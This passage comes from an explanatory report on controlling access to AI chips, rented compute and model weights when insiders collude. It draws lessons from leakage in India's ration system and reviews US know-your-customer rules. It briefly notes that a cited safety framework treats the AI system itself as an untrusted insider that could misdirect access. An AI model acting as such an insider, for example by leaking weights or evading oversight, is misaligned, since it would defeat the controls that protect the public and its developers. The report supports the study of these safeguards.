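# Access control for AI compute and model weights when insiders collude

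## What is being controlled, and who stands between provider and recipient

Access control for AI covers the rules and mechanisms that determine who may obtain the specialised chips that train and run AI models, rent computing time on those chips, use a finished model, or obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Governments and AI developers both practise it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and developers hold back some models, or some functions of them, because a criminal or a hostile state could use them to attack computer networks or make weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind aims to stop bad actors from getting enough access to dangerous capabilities to cause severe harm, partly by guarding the weights and partly by restricting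 who may use the model.

Nearly all access to AI compute and model weights passes through intermediaries. For example, a reseller signs up the cloud customer, a shipping agent fills in the destination, and an engineer has permission to copy the model weights. In this report, a distributor is anyone between the provider and the recipient who can grant, deliver or record access. An insider is a person or firm whose authorised role gives it the means to misdirect that access, so most distributors are insiders even if they never abuse the position. Collusion is an agreement between two or more parties, at least one of them an insider, to defeat a check that each should have upheld. For example, checking a customer's passport gives little protection if the clerk who checks it is part of the agreement.

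### What there is to hand out

Chips pass through the most hands between provider and recipient. One company designs an AI chip and usually another manufactures it. Server builders mount the chips in racks, wholesalers and resellers sell the racks, freight firms carry them, and a data centre operator installs them. The designer usually knows its first buyer well but knows little about the last one. It relies on order staff at the manufacturer and the server builder to report what left the factory, on the reseller's sales staff for the buyer's name, on the freight agent for the destination, and on the data centre's managers to confirm that the machines are still where they should be. Any of these people can give a false answer. But because chips are physical objects, any that go to the wrong buyer are missing from the right one, and an inspector who hasn't been bribed can check for them in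 person.

With rented compute, a cloud provider keeps the chips and sells hours on them. Its sales and support staff open accounts and approve requests for large numbers of chips, and its administrators can change what an account may do. Some customers come through a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk and signs them up itself, so the provider sends one bill and serves many people it has never dealt with. The last person in the chain is the customer's administrator, who can let someone else use the company's account. Unlike chip sellers, cloud providers meter the hours and can stop the service, but they cannot take back a model that someone has already trained.

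A developer can also keep the weights and sell only the use of the model, through a chat page or an API (which lets one program send requests to another). *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) calls the organisation that develops a general-purpose model the upstream provider, and the one that puts a product containing it on the market the downstream provider. People who use the product may have no dealings with the developer. For models with dangerous capabilities, Shah and colleagues suggest restricting use to vetted groups and vetted purposes, which makes the employee who does the vetting a new insider. Other insiders work at the downstream provider, which holds the credentials; at the vetted organisation, where a colleague can borrow a login; and at the outside contractors that test a model before its release.

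Model weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer or its monitoring. The chain from the developer's storage is short and includes the researchers who train the model, the engineers who serve it to customers, sometimes a contractor, and often the staff of a cloud company whose machines hold the file. Anyone with permission to read the file can also give a copy to someone else. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory check won't reveal the theft. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can reach the weights on their own authority by building interfaces that let staff do their ordinary work without handling the file. They also treat the AI system itself as an untrusted insider, a risk that vetting staff does not address.

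### The ration shop

For AI, measurements of what goes missing along these chains are limited. Food programmes have struggled with dishonest distributors for decades, and some have measured their losses carefully. The largest is India's Public Distribution System (PDS), which supplies grain through licensed shops to households, not all of them poor. PRS's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis Food and Public Distribution*, a budget briefing by an Indian research organisation, puts the number of beneficiaries at about 806 million in August 2025. Most are entitled to 5 kg of grain per person per month, while the poorest households get 35 kg per household. The grain has been free since January 2023, and the government has approved free supply until 2029. Before 2023, cardholders paid 3 rupees a kilo for rice and 2 rupees a kilo for wheat, which *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*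 (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) puts at 80 to 90% below the market price.

A dealer is tempted to divert grain because he must hand it over for next to nothing and could sell it at full price on the open market. Honest trade also earns him little. The Planning Commission's *Performance Evaluation of Targeted Public Distribution System (TPDS)* (2005), a survey of 240 shops and 3,600 households by the Indian government's planning body, found that only about 23% of the shops earned a 12% annual return on their working capital. It concluded that the rest stayed in business by diverting grain. Making the grain free for recipients has, if anything, widened the gap between the two prices, since supplying a kilo cost the government 40.4 rupees for rice and 28.5 rupees for wheat in 2024-25, according to PRS.

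The dealer is the last of several insiders. Grain leaves the depots of the Food Corporation of India, the government-owned company that buys and stores it, and passes through state officials, truckers and, in some places, wholesalers before it reaches a shop. The Planning Commission noted that when somebody draws grain on a false ration card, any or all of them can profit.

### Five tasks, and which of them the dealer touches

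Handing out a ration involves several tasks, which may be controlled by one person or divided among several. Allu, Deo and Devalkar (2018), in *Alternatives to Aadhaar-based Biometrics in the Public Distribution System*, divide the process into registration, when a household joins the programme, and the transaction, when it collects its grain. A finer division into enrolment, authentication, authorisation, delivery and record-keeping helps in judging safeguards. The state of Jharkhand, which began putting electronic devices in its ration shops in 2016, shows how these tasks can be separated.

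Enrolment puts a name on the list. State officials decided which families were eligible and issued the cards. Households went to special camps or government offices to link their cards to Aadhaar, the national identity number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. Dealers had no part in enrolment, but they operated the machine for authentication, which checks that the person at the counter is who they claim to be. The dealer entered the card number, picked the person present from the names on the screen, and had them place a finger on the scanner. In 81% of shops the device compared the print with the central database on the spot, while in 15% it only stored the print for later upload.

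Authorisation determines what an authenticated person may receive. Government rules set the balance shown on the device, so the dealer had no formal say in it. But he had full control of delivery because he weighed the grain. He also entered the amount he claimed to have handed over, and the government treated that digital ledger as the truth. As a safeguard, the device printed a receipt and read the transaction aloud in Hindi, but its speaker had a volume control, and recipients often told Muralidharan and colleagues that they got no receipt or heard nothing.

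The Jharkhand dealer handled authentication, delivery and record-keeping, but the fingerprint constrained him only in authentication. A cloud reseller can have more control. It may recruit customers, review their documents, set their spending limits, switch on the service and keep the only customer list, so that the provider sees only total usage. An engineer with access to weights doesn't decide who is permitted to have them but can deliver them alone, and whether anyone notices depends on who maintains the logs.

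### A hundred kilos

Identity fraud and quantity fraud need separate names because a safeguard against one may not prevent the other. Identity fraud means collecting an entitlement in the name of someone who does not exist, is not eligible or did not ask for it. Quantity fraud means giving a correctly identified recipient less than the record says and taking the rest. A cloud reseller commits identity fraud if it opens an account for an invented company. It commits quantity fraud if it records 1,000 hours of compute for a real university, supplies 800 and sells the other 200 elsewhere.

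With or without cheating, a system can also grant access to someone not entitled to it (an inclusion error) or refuse someone who is (an exclusion error). Muralidharan and colleagues describe the choice of identity requirements as a trade-off between these errors, and note that a corrupt intermediary can worsen both at once by adding fake names to the roll and taking part of what real recipients are owed. Two Indian states show the trade-off. Tamil Nadu entitled every cardholder to subsidised grain, and the Planning Commission recorded no exclusion error there, but half of the grain meant for the poor went to households above the poverty line. In West Bengal, only about 8% went to such households, but the exclusion error was 32%.

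Suppose a shop has twenty names on its roll at 5 kg each, so the government sends 100 kg. Two of the names are invented. One real person gets nothing because her fingerprint won't scan. The remaining seventeen each sign for 5 kg and get 4 kg.

| Names on the roll | Sent (kg) | Recorded as issued (kg) | Received by entitled people (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 invented | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 real, refused | 5 | 0 | 0 |
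| 17 real, given short weight | 85 | 85 | 68 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 68 |

Diversion, or leakage, is the amount the provider sends out minus the amount the intended recipients receive, which is 32 kg here. A reliable fingerprint check at the counter would stop the 10 kg of identity fraud, because invented recipients have no fingerprints to scan. Comparing deliveries with the shop's records would reveal the missing 5 kg that should still be on the shelf. Neither check would detect the 17 kg of quantity fraud, because those customers are correctly identified and the shop's records add up. To detect it, somebody has to ask the customers what they took home, or weigh it.

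Recipients sometimes take part in the fraud. The Planning Commission's field teams found that many poor families did not collect their full ration, because they had migrated for work or employers paid them in grain at harvest time. The dealer sold what they left and often gave the cardholder part of the proceeds. A cardholder who has taken a share is unlikely to report the dealer.

### How much went missing

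The commonly cited grain diversion rate for the early 2000s, 73%, looks too high. Muralidharan and colleagues give it as the Planning Commission's estimate for 2003, but the Commission's own accounts show a lower rate. In 2003-04 the central government issued 14.07 million tonnes of grain for the poor to sixteen large states. Poor families received 5.93 million tonnes, households above the poverty line received 3.02 million, and 5.12 million left the supply chain. That makes 36% stolen or sold off, or 58% if grain that reached the wrong households counts as well. The 73% may come from a different calculation in the same Planning Commission report, by which the government spent 3.65 rupees to transfer one rupee to the poor, so each rupee of subsidy was worth 27 paise to them. The missing 73 paise include the expense of moving grain through public agencies at more than it cost in local markets,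 which is waste but not diversion.

The 36% figure, by contrast, is probably too low because it omits short weight, where dealers hand over less than the full ration. Field teams heard that this was universal but had no way to measure it. About 17 points of the 36% went through ghost cards, meaning cards in excess of the number of households or cards held by someone other than their owner. Another 20 points were rations that cardholders had not collected and dealers sold.

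Drèze and Khera (2015), in *Understanding Leakages in the Public Distribution System*, used a simpler method. They compared the grain that the Food Corporation released with the amount that households in a national survey reported buying. In 2011-12 the Corporation released 51.4 million tonnes and households reported buying 30.0 million, a leakage of 42%. The same method gave 54% for 2004-05. Their measure counts grain as delivered if it reached any household, rich or poor, and includes the quota for households above the poverty line, so it is not directly comparable with the Commission's numbers. The estimate also depends on the survey. Leakage in 2011-12 was 32% when they used a second survey, which asked about public services in more detail and which they thought might be more reliable.

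Average leakage rates obscure large differences between states and between quotas. By the first survey's estimates, leakage in Bihar fell from 91% to 24% between the two years, while in Uttar Pradesh it stayed at about 58%. The quota for households above the poverty line leaked far more than the quota for the poor, 67% against 30%. Drèze and Khera attribute this to arbitrary yearly changes in allocations to the better-off households. Many of those households didn't know what they were due, so they had no reason to complain when it didn't arrive, and dealers kept them uninformed.

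More recently, *Rationalising Public Distribution System in India*, from the Delhi think tank ICRIER, put the loss at almost 28% for 2022-23. The Department of Food and Public Distribution's *Corruption in Public Distribution System* (2024), a parliamentary answer, rejects the estimate, saying it confuses the grain states collect from depots with the grain they hand out, and so counts stocks in transit, reserves and supplies for other welfare schemes as stolen. Stocks in transit should matter little over a full year, since they eventually arrive. Supplies for other schemes would matter if the estimate includes them. Drèze and Khera had already faulted the same think tank's earlier figure of 47% for 2011-12, partly for including such supplies.

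These arguments are only possible because both ends of the chain can be measured. The government knows the tonnage it released, and households can report what they received in the same unit and mostly have no reason to hide it. Researchers can survey a random sample of households, and in the Jharkhand experiment they could compare what the government sent to a shop with what that shop's customers reported receiving. With AI, at best only the supply end can be measured. A manufacturer can count the chips it ships, but a buyer who should never have had them will not report them in a survey. When weights are stolen, the rightful holder still has them, so there is no shortfall to measure.

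There are four broad views on how to deal with distributors who may be dishonest. One is to verify recipients so that nobody can get access under a false name, using fingerprints in ration shops or, for cloud computing, know-your-customer (KYC) duties borrowed from banking. Another is to check the distributor's accounts, mainly through reconciliation, which bases the size of each new delivery on the stock that should remain according to the distributor's own records. Security engineers tend to prefer splitting authority, so that no insider can release anything alone, and having the hardware enforce the limits. The opposing view is that every added check turns away people who have a right to be served, so checks should be limited.

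## The case for verifying who the recipient is

Supporters of identity checks argue that a provider can't refuse a buyer on a sanctions list if the buyer can sign up under any name. If an unknown customer does harm, investigators can't trace them and courts can't punish them. Closing the account achieves little, because the same person can open another the next day. They consider other safeguards secondary, since an auditor who discovers that compute went to the wrong place still needs to know who received it.

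*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, makes the case for verifying who cloud computing customers are. It describes foreign hackers who rent servers from American companies, use them to steal data or spy, and quickly move to other rented servers. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, so investigators may not learn a hacker's name even after serving a legal demand.

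Verification works best against identity fraud. A cloud reseller can't hide a forbidden customer behind an invented company if someone other than the reseller must confirm that each account has a real owner. Many proposals, however, leave that check to the reseller.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how banks' know-your-customer duties could apply to companies that rent out AI chips. American banks must identify their customers, find out who owns the corporate ones, assess the risk each poses, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity. In 2023 American cloud providers had no such duty. Export rules stopped certain Chinese organisations from buying advanced chips but not from renting them.

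Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting compute to Chinese customers because they thought it would cost American providers business and push China to build its own supply. They also saw renting as easier to control than selling, since a provider can cut off a customer but a government can't recall an exported chip.

Their scheme begins with a threshold, so that providers check only the customers who matter most. They proposed setting it at the total number of arithmetic operations that developers had used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Providers already have the data for this because they bill by the chip-hour. If the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, one chip-hour is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A customer then reaches the threshold after about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is 5,000 chips running at full speed for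 23 days.

Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. The customer in this example would trigger them around days 12 and 19. If the identity checks were still incomplete at 100%, the provider would cut off access. They expect most providers to know much sooner, because a customer who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. They also expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less computing power than a leading developer or about the same amount.

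The high threshold is partly meant to limit costs. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, and Egan and Heim wanted the burden to fall on only a handful of large providers and customers. They proposed that the government review the threshold regularly. It might be lowered if better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing, or raised if defences against misuse improved.

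A customer above the threshold has to show who it is and who controls it. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number or equivalent, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It also identifies its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control over it or owns at least 25% of it, and gives their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider checks these details against government registries. The provider also asks what the computing is for and, where relevant, who will sublease it.

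Egan and Heim thought this information would be easy to collect because companies already give much of it to their banks. They worried more about shell companies, which exist on paper and can hide their owners. They hoped for help from a rule due to start in January 2024 that would make companies disclose their real owners to the US Treasury. But the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025, so cloud providers can't rely on the rule to reveal who owns an American firm.

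The provider would then rate each customer's risk by comparing the customer with a high-risk profile defined by the government. A customer might match because it appears on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. It might also match because its owners have strong ties to a country of concern, its funding is of unclear origin, or it requests far more computing than the leading models need. Some of these signs are broad. For example, a director's affiliation with a research institute in a country of concern could count, which would also bring honest researchers under suspicion.

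The provider would keep monitoring the customer's use of chips after opening the account. If a customer said it wanted to run a finished model, but its usage looked more like training a new one, the provider would ask questions. It could notice the mismatch from the number of chips, the way they are networked and the hours they run, without reading the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify this way, because training and running a model can both take a lot of computing.

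Providers would keep records of the customers they accepted or refused above the threshold, and report those that matched the high-risk profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The government could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. Providers would also share information so that a customer couldn't stay below the threshold by dividing a project among several of them. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their payments into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and Congress made the splitting itself a crime. Egan and Heim suggest cryptographic methods that let two cloud companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists.

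All of this assumes that the provider is willing to carry it out. Egan and Heim ask how a regulator would notice a provider that deliberately ignored its duties, and they propose penalties, government investigations and rewards for employees who report violations. Experience in banking suggests that penalties matter. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid it. But a bank has a licence and a reputation to protect, while a small reseller set up to serve forbidden customers may have neither. Rewarding the reseller's employees for reporting violations won't help much if they all share in the profits.

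The threshold also misses some specialised models that, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing much computing. Egan and Heim also leave out the computing used to run finished models. This is a serious omission when weights are stolen, because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a thief could stay well below the limit.

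### The US rule on foreign cloud customers

The rule that the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024 was broader in one respect, because its identity checks covered foreign customers of American cloud infrastructure regardless of how much computing they used, even on a free trial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), compared these duties with know-your-customer requirements in other industries and invited comments until 29 April.

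AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed rule in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Before opening an account, a provider would have to collect the foreign customer's name, address, beneficial owners, source of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also record where the customer intended to use the service and the IP addresses used to log in. It could verify identity through documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed "a reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.

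A provider that couldn't form that belief would follow its own written procedures on when to refuse, restrict or close the account. It could let the customer use the account under restrictions while the checks continued. It would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. These provisions mostly help investigators trace customers, by giving them a name, a payment trail and a log of connections even if the customer has gone.

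Once a provider had verified that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rest of the identity rules no longer applied. So the provider had to establish nationality first, and it had to exercise reasonable diligence over anyone who claimed to be American. The checks would do little about an American customer acting for somebody abroad.

This rule covered foreign resellers in more detail than Egan and Heim's scheme did. An American provider would have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers had and applied a written identity programme, and give the programme to the Commerce Department within ten days of a request. Every year it would list its foreign resellers and report how many foreign customers remained unverified. If evidence showed that a reseller wasn't applying its programme, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that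 the reseller had failed to fix the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

These duties would give the provider a reason to care whom its resellers serve, since it could no longer claim that it dealt only with the reseller. They are weaker when the reseller colludes with the customer. The reseller would still check the customer's documents and write the records, so it could produce a complete file for a customer it knew to be a front. The Commerce Department could assess providers' programmes and ask for audits, but a provider would have to cut off a reseller only after receiving evidence of a failure.

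When the department first consulted on the idea in 2021, some commenters raised a simpler objection, that the rule wouldn't work because skilled attackers would get round identity checks. The checks could still help, because a false identity takes money and effort to obtain, and its payment details and login records may lead investigators to someone. But the objection does suggest that the checks would deter careless offenders more than a foreign intelligence service.

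The proposal had a second part specific to AI. Providers would report to the Commerce Department when they knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would send similar reports through the provider.

The two parts of the rule are based on different executive orders. An order of January 2021 told the department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. A second order, of October 2023, called for the reports on AI training and for identity checks by foreign resellers. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) records. The same notice, which extended the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in March 2026, still lists the 2021 order among the measures taken under that emergency. The identity checks on direct customers therefore still have their original basis,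 but the resellers' duties and the AI reports do not. AGORA still listed the whole rule as a proposal in March 2025, more than a year after its publication.

### Who may rent a controlled chip

Knowing a customer's name doesn't give a provider or a government the legal power to refuse that customer. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't treat providing cloud computing as an export. A Chinese company that needs a licence to buy a chip may therefore be able to rent the same chip in an overseas data centre without a licence.

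The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licences for it and penalise violations (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. A Republican and a Democratic senator announced a Senate version on 17 December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the bill, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

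The Remote Access Security Act was still moving through Congress on 30 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). Other chip bills may overtake it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cited unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act.

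The Commerce Department has introduced identity checks through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule from January, changed how the bureau reviews applications to export certain advanced chips. According to Mayer Brown (2026), an applicant must confirm that no prohibited party will get remote access to the chips. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the requirements cover the know-your-customer procedures of the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips, and call for identifying customers who use the chips remotely from places including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

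Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that another rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or some other countries. An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with covered chips it already has. If that account is right, the department has closed part of the gap without waiting for Congress, by regulating the data centre's use of the chips instead of the rental itself.

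Each of these licence conditions requires the seller or the data centre to vouch for the people further down the chain. This is useful because the government can punish someone if the information proves false. But the government still relies on a company that earns money from the remote users to tell it who they are.

### Vetting the users of restricted models

AI developers use identity in a similar way when they withhold a model, or some of its functions, from the public. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to a restricted model through Project Glasswing. OpenAI limits the cyber functions of its Astra model and provides access to them through a programme called Daybreak. Both companies are applying Shah and colleagues' proposal to restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and purposes.

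Cyber capabilities show why a developer might consider who is making a request as well as what it asks for. A security engineer repairing a bank's software and a thief attacking it both need to find its flaws, so they may ask the model identical questions. Refusing both leaves the bank exposed, and answering both helps the thief. If the developer knows that one request comes from the bank's security team, it has a reason to treat the two differently.

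Vetting an organisation can establish that it exists, does the work it claims to do, and has agreed to conditions of use, but not which employee is using the access. The developer needs individual logins to identify the employee, and it usually has to rely on the organisation's administrator to give them to the right people and withdraw them when someone leaves.

An identity check on an ordinary account verifies less. A developer that asks for a passport at sign-up can link the account to a named person and may be able to stop a banned user from returning under a new email address. But the passport doesn't show who the person works for or why they want the model, and a check at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account a month later.

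### The fingerprint at the ration shop

India built a comparable system for a far larger population and went further than most cloud proposals by checking the recipient at each collection. The first step comes when a person enrols in Aadhaar, long before they visit a shop. The authority that runs Aadhaar compares their fingerprints and iris scans with those already on file, to stop one person from obtaining two numbers under different names.

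Officials then link the Aadhaar numbers of household members to the family's ration card. If the same number appears on two cards, one of them is probably a duplicate. If nobody can supply a number for a name on the roll, the name may be invented, or it may belong to a real person who never enrolled or whose details a clerk mistyped. An official can't tell which from the missing number alone.

The device at the shop has a simpler task than the enrolment system. The dealer has already selected a name from the card, so the database only has to compare the new print with the one on file for that person and return yes or no. One family member can collect for everybody, so in a household of five with 5 kg each, a single match releases 25 kg and shows that one of the five came to the shop.

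Fingerprints sometimes fail to scan, particularly those of people whose hands are worn from manual work. The fallback is a one-time password, a short code that the system sends to the recipient's registered mobile phone. The recipient tells the dealer the code, and the dealer enters it. This helps people who have a working phone, but it is weaker evidence than a fingerprint match, which shows that a particular finger touched the scanner. Anyone who can read messages on the phone can pass the code on.

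A fingerprint scanner's network connection matters as much as the fingerprint. Muralidharan and colleagues found that some Jharkhand shops had offline devices, which only stored the print for later upload. These devices couldn't turn away an impostor at the counter. At best, they left evidence for someone to examine after the grain was gone.

The proposed American cloud rule contained a similar delay, since a provider could let a new customer use an account while it was still checking their identity. If the check fails, the provider can close the account, which limits the loss to what the customer has already used. That earlier use may not matter if the customer only wanted to run a website, but a customer who has finished training a model by then can keep the weights.

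By design, the device can block an invented name, a duplicate and, in an online shop, a stranger collecting on somebody else's card. How much grain these checks saved in practice has to be measured by experiment.

### What each method proves

Cloud companies, AI developers and ration shops draw on the same few ways of checking identity. The hardware key, which India's ration shops don't use, is a small device that holds a secret code and proves to a website that the holder has the code without revealing it. Companies issue these keys because staff can't give away the secret over the telephone, as they could a password.

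| Method | What a successful check shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Somebody presented papers that match a real person or company | Whether the presenter is that person, and whether the company acts for someone else |
| Fingerprint, compared online | The finger at the scanner matches the one on file | Whether the enrolment was honest |
| One-time password | Somebody could read a message sent to the registered phone | Who was holding the phone |
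| Hardware key | Somebody has the enrolled device | Whether its owner lent it or lost it |
| Organisational vetting | The organisation exists and met the vetter's conditions | Which employee is using the access, and for what |

The methods complement one another. Documents connect an account to a legal person, whom a court can punish. A hardware key or fingerprint connects the current user to whoever enrolled, but by itself it can't supply that person's legal name. A developer that wants to know that a particular engineer at a bank is using its model needs the bank's documents, a list of the bank's approved staff and a key for each of them.

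That combination is only as reliable as the enrolment. If the administrator at the bank registers a friend as an employee, the friend's key will work and the logs will show an approved user every time. A ration official who adds a real person to the roll of a village where she doesn't live creates the same problem, because her fingerprint will match. Biometrics make it hard to enrol someone who doesn't exist, but they don't stop an insider from giving a real person an entitlement she shouldn't have.

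Biometrics also suit some recipients better than others. Fingerprints work for a ration programme because the recipient is a person who comes to the counter. They are less useful for large purchases of compute when the customer is a company, whose owners may never touch the computers it rents. The provider usually needs to know who controls the company, and has to work that out from corporate records the company helped to create. Biometrics are more useful within a company, for checking which of its engineers is opening a file of weights.

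Every method in the table checks something about the recipient, but none checks what the distributor handed over. In the shop with the hundred kilos, seventeen real customers each signed for 5 kg and received 4. All of them could have passed a passport check, a fingerprint match and a hardware key test, and the dealer would still have kept 17 kg. A reseller can cheat in the same way by charging a real university for 1,000 hours of compute and supplying 800. The reseller's customer file is accurate, and the university's verified identity makes the false invoice more convincing.

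Identity checks also become less effective after delivery. A verified company can sublet its chips, a vetted tester can lend a login, and an engineer whose fingerprint opened the storage room can walk out with a copy of the weights. Egan and Heim try to extend the check by asking about sublessors and watching for changes in use. These measures depend on what customers choose to disclose and whether providers want to detect such changes.

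Supporters can fairly reply that a verified name gives investigators a starting point and gives the person behind it a reason to fear being caught. This is true when somebody notices the loss. In the case of the short-changed university, however, the records show an ordinary sale to a genuine customer, so investigators have no reason to look into it until someone compares the records with what the university received.

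## The case for checking the distributor's accounts

Supporters of account checks think that governments put too much effort into checking customers. Someone who collects on a neighbour's ration card gains one household's grain for a month, while the dealer handles everybody's grain, writes the records and has the most to gain from falsifying them. Jharkhand had about 36,000 ration shops for 26 million recipients, so an average shop served some 720 people and, at 5 kg each, received about 3.6 tonnes a month. A dealer who held back a tenth from every customer would gain 360 kg a month. Each customer would lose only half a kilo, which is hardly worth a day's travel to complain about.

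The proposed remedy is to compare what the provider sent, what the distributor recorded and what recipients received. The provider can easily check its shipments against the distributor's records, since it can hold both on one computer. It is harder to check those records against what people received, because that requires evidence the distributor doesn't control.

### How a dealer gets past the fingerprint

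Fingerprint checks work best against fraud that uses invented customers, but Jharkhand had little of that fraud left. Muralidharan and colleagues sampled 3,960 ration cards and sent field teams to find the households. If a team searched every hamlet without finding a household, another team member questioned village leaders, and two neighbours had to confirm that nobody had heard of the family. The teams concluded that 59 of the households didn't exist and couldn't determine whether another 61 did, so at most 3% of the cards belonged to invented households.

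Insiders can also leave a real name on the roll and change the identity linked to it. Police investigators in Uttar Pradesh say that officials and dealers did this in the Bareilly, Agra and Meerut divisions between 2015 and 2018. Banerjee (2025), in *Ration loot in Uttar Pradesh*, reports that officials replaced the Aadhaar details of genuine cardholders with those of other people, some of them children. The substitute's fingerprint matched the Aadhaar number on the card, so the scanner approved the release of grain. A single Aadhaar number was used for up to 100 recipients.

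According to Free Press Journal's *UP Ration Scam*, the officials put the genuine details back before sending their reports to the state government, so the state saw a list of real people who had apparently collected their food. Some of those people thought the government had struck them off or supplies had stopped.

Dealers could hardly have done this alone, because someone with permission had to edit the database. By May 2025 the investigators had resolved 110 of 134 cases and recommended action against district supply officers and senior administrators as well as dealers. Much of this is still the investigators' allegation, although Banerjee mentions that they had filed charges in one case.

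Uttar Pradesh responded by ordering scanners that check for live blood flow. These should reject silicone copies of fingerprints, but they will still accept a living accomplice whose Aadhaar number an official has attached to someone else's card. A search for Aadhaar numbers that appeared on dozens of cards could have caught this fraud if it was run before the officials restored the genuine details. A permanent log of every change to a card, stored where the district office couldn't edit it, would also have helped. AI developers face a similar risk in account recovery, because a support worker who can attach a new hardware key to a vetted researcher's account can give anyone access to it.

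Quantity fraud doesn't require a false identity. In June 2022, a network of welfare campaigners held a public hearing on ration shops in Jharkhand's West Singhbhum district. Siraj Dutta, an activist in the network, described the results for the Indian news site Scroll.in. In the village of Kainuwa, the network checked 40 ration cards and found that the cardholders had received 57% of their grain between February and April. In San Kuchia, a team that included the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera checked 100 cards and found that the cardholders had received 35% of their grain in February and 33% in March. In both villages, the dealer had recorded the full amount.

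At the time, a pandemic scheme entitled most recipients to 10 kg each instead of the usual 5 kg. A family of five was due 50 kg, but at the San Kuchia rate it would have taken home about 17 kg in March. Many people at the hearing didn't know about the double entitlement. Others gave their fingerprints, and dealers then told them to come back for their grain next month or that it had lapsed.

The figures are weak evidence about the state as a whole, because they come from only two villages and campaigners probably looked where people were complaining. An independent survey in 2017, which Dutta also cites, found that cardholders in Jharkhand were getting only about 10% less than their due. But the villages show how large the gap between a fingerprint record and a delivery can become. Jharkhand had begun to require a separate fingerprint for each item, up to five per visit, which Biometric Update's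 *Corruption, costs and cut-offs* describes as an attempt to tackle quantity fraud. The extra fingerprints only reconfirm that the customer was in the shop, without anyone checking the weight of what was handed over.

Identity checks also need exceptions, such as Jharkhand's one-time passwords and offline devices, and distributors can abuse these. The state chose each device's mode, so dealers couldn't declare the network down whenever they liked. The 2017 survey suggests that dealers didn't need the offline exception to withhold goods, since customers got about 10% less than they were owed both in villages with online devices and in villages with offline ones.

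A provider can look for abuse by counting how often each distributor uses an exception. If half of one shop's customers fail the scanner and only one in twenty fail at nearby shops, someone should visit the shop to check for abuse or a broken scanner.

### Bargaining over the record

People sign for grain they haven't received partly because refusing can leave them worse off. Muralidharan and colleagues show this with a small bargaining model. A government sends a dealer one unit of grain per period for each name on the roll. A share γ of the grain is never collected, because the people listed don't exist, have moved away or don't think it's worth the trip, and the dealer keeps it. Everyone else bargains with the dealer and gets a fraction b of their unit. This fraction tends to be higher for customers who can complain to local leaders, and lower when the dealer can plausibly claim that the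 government sent too little.

If the government always sends the full amount, the average split per name is:

- dealer: γ + (1 − γ)(1 − b)
- recipients: (1 − γ)b

Suppose 10% of recipients never collect and the rest get 80% of what they are owed. The dealer then keeps 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28 of each unit, and recipients get 0.72.

Now the government bases each shipment on a record of the previous one, which the dealer and the recipient must submit together. It sends the quantity the record shows, or nothing if they submit no record. This soon ends theft from people who never collect their grain. The dealer can keep their grain once, but he can't get anyone to sign for it, so no more arrives in their names.

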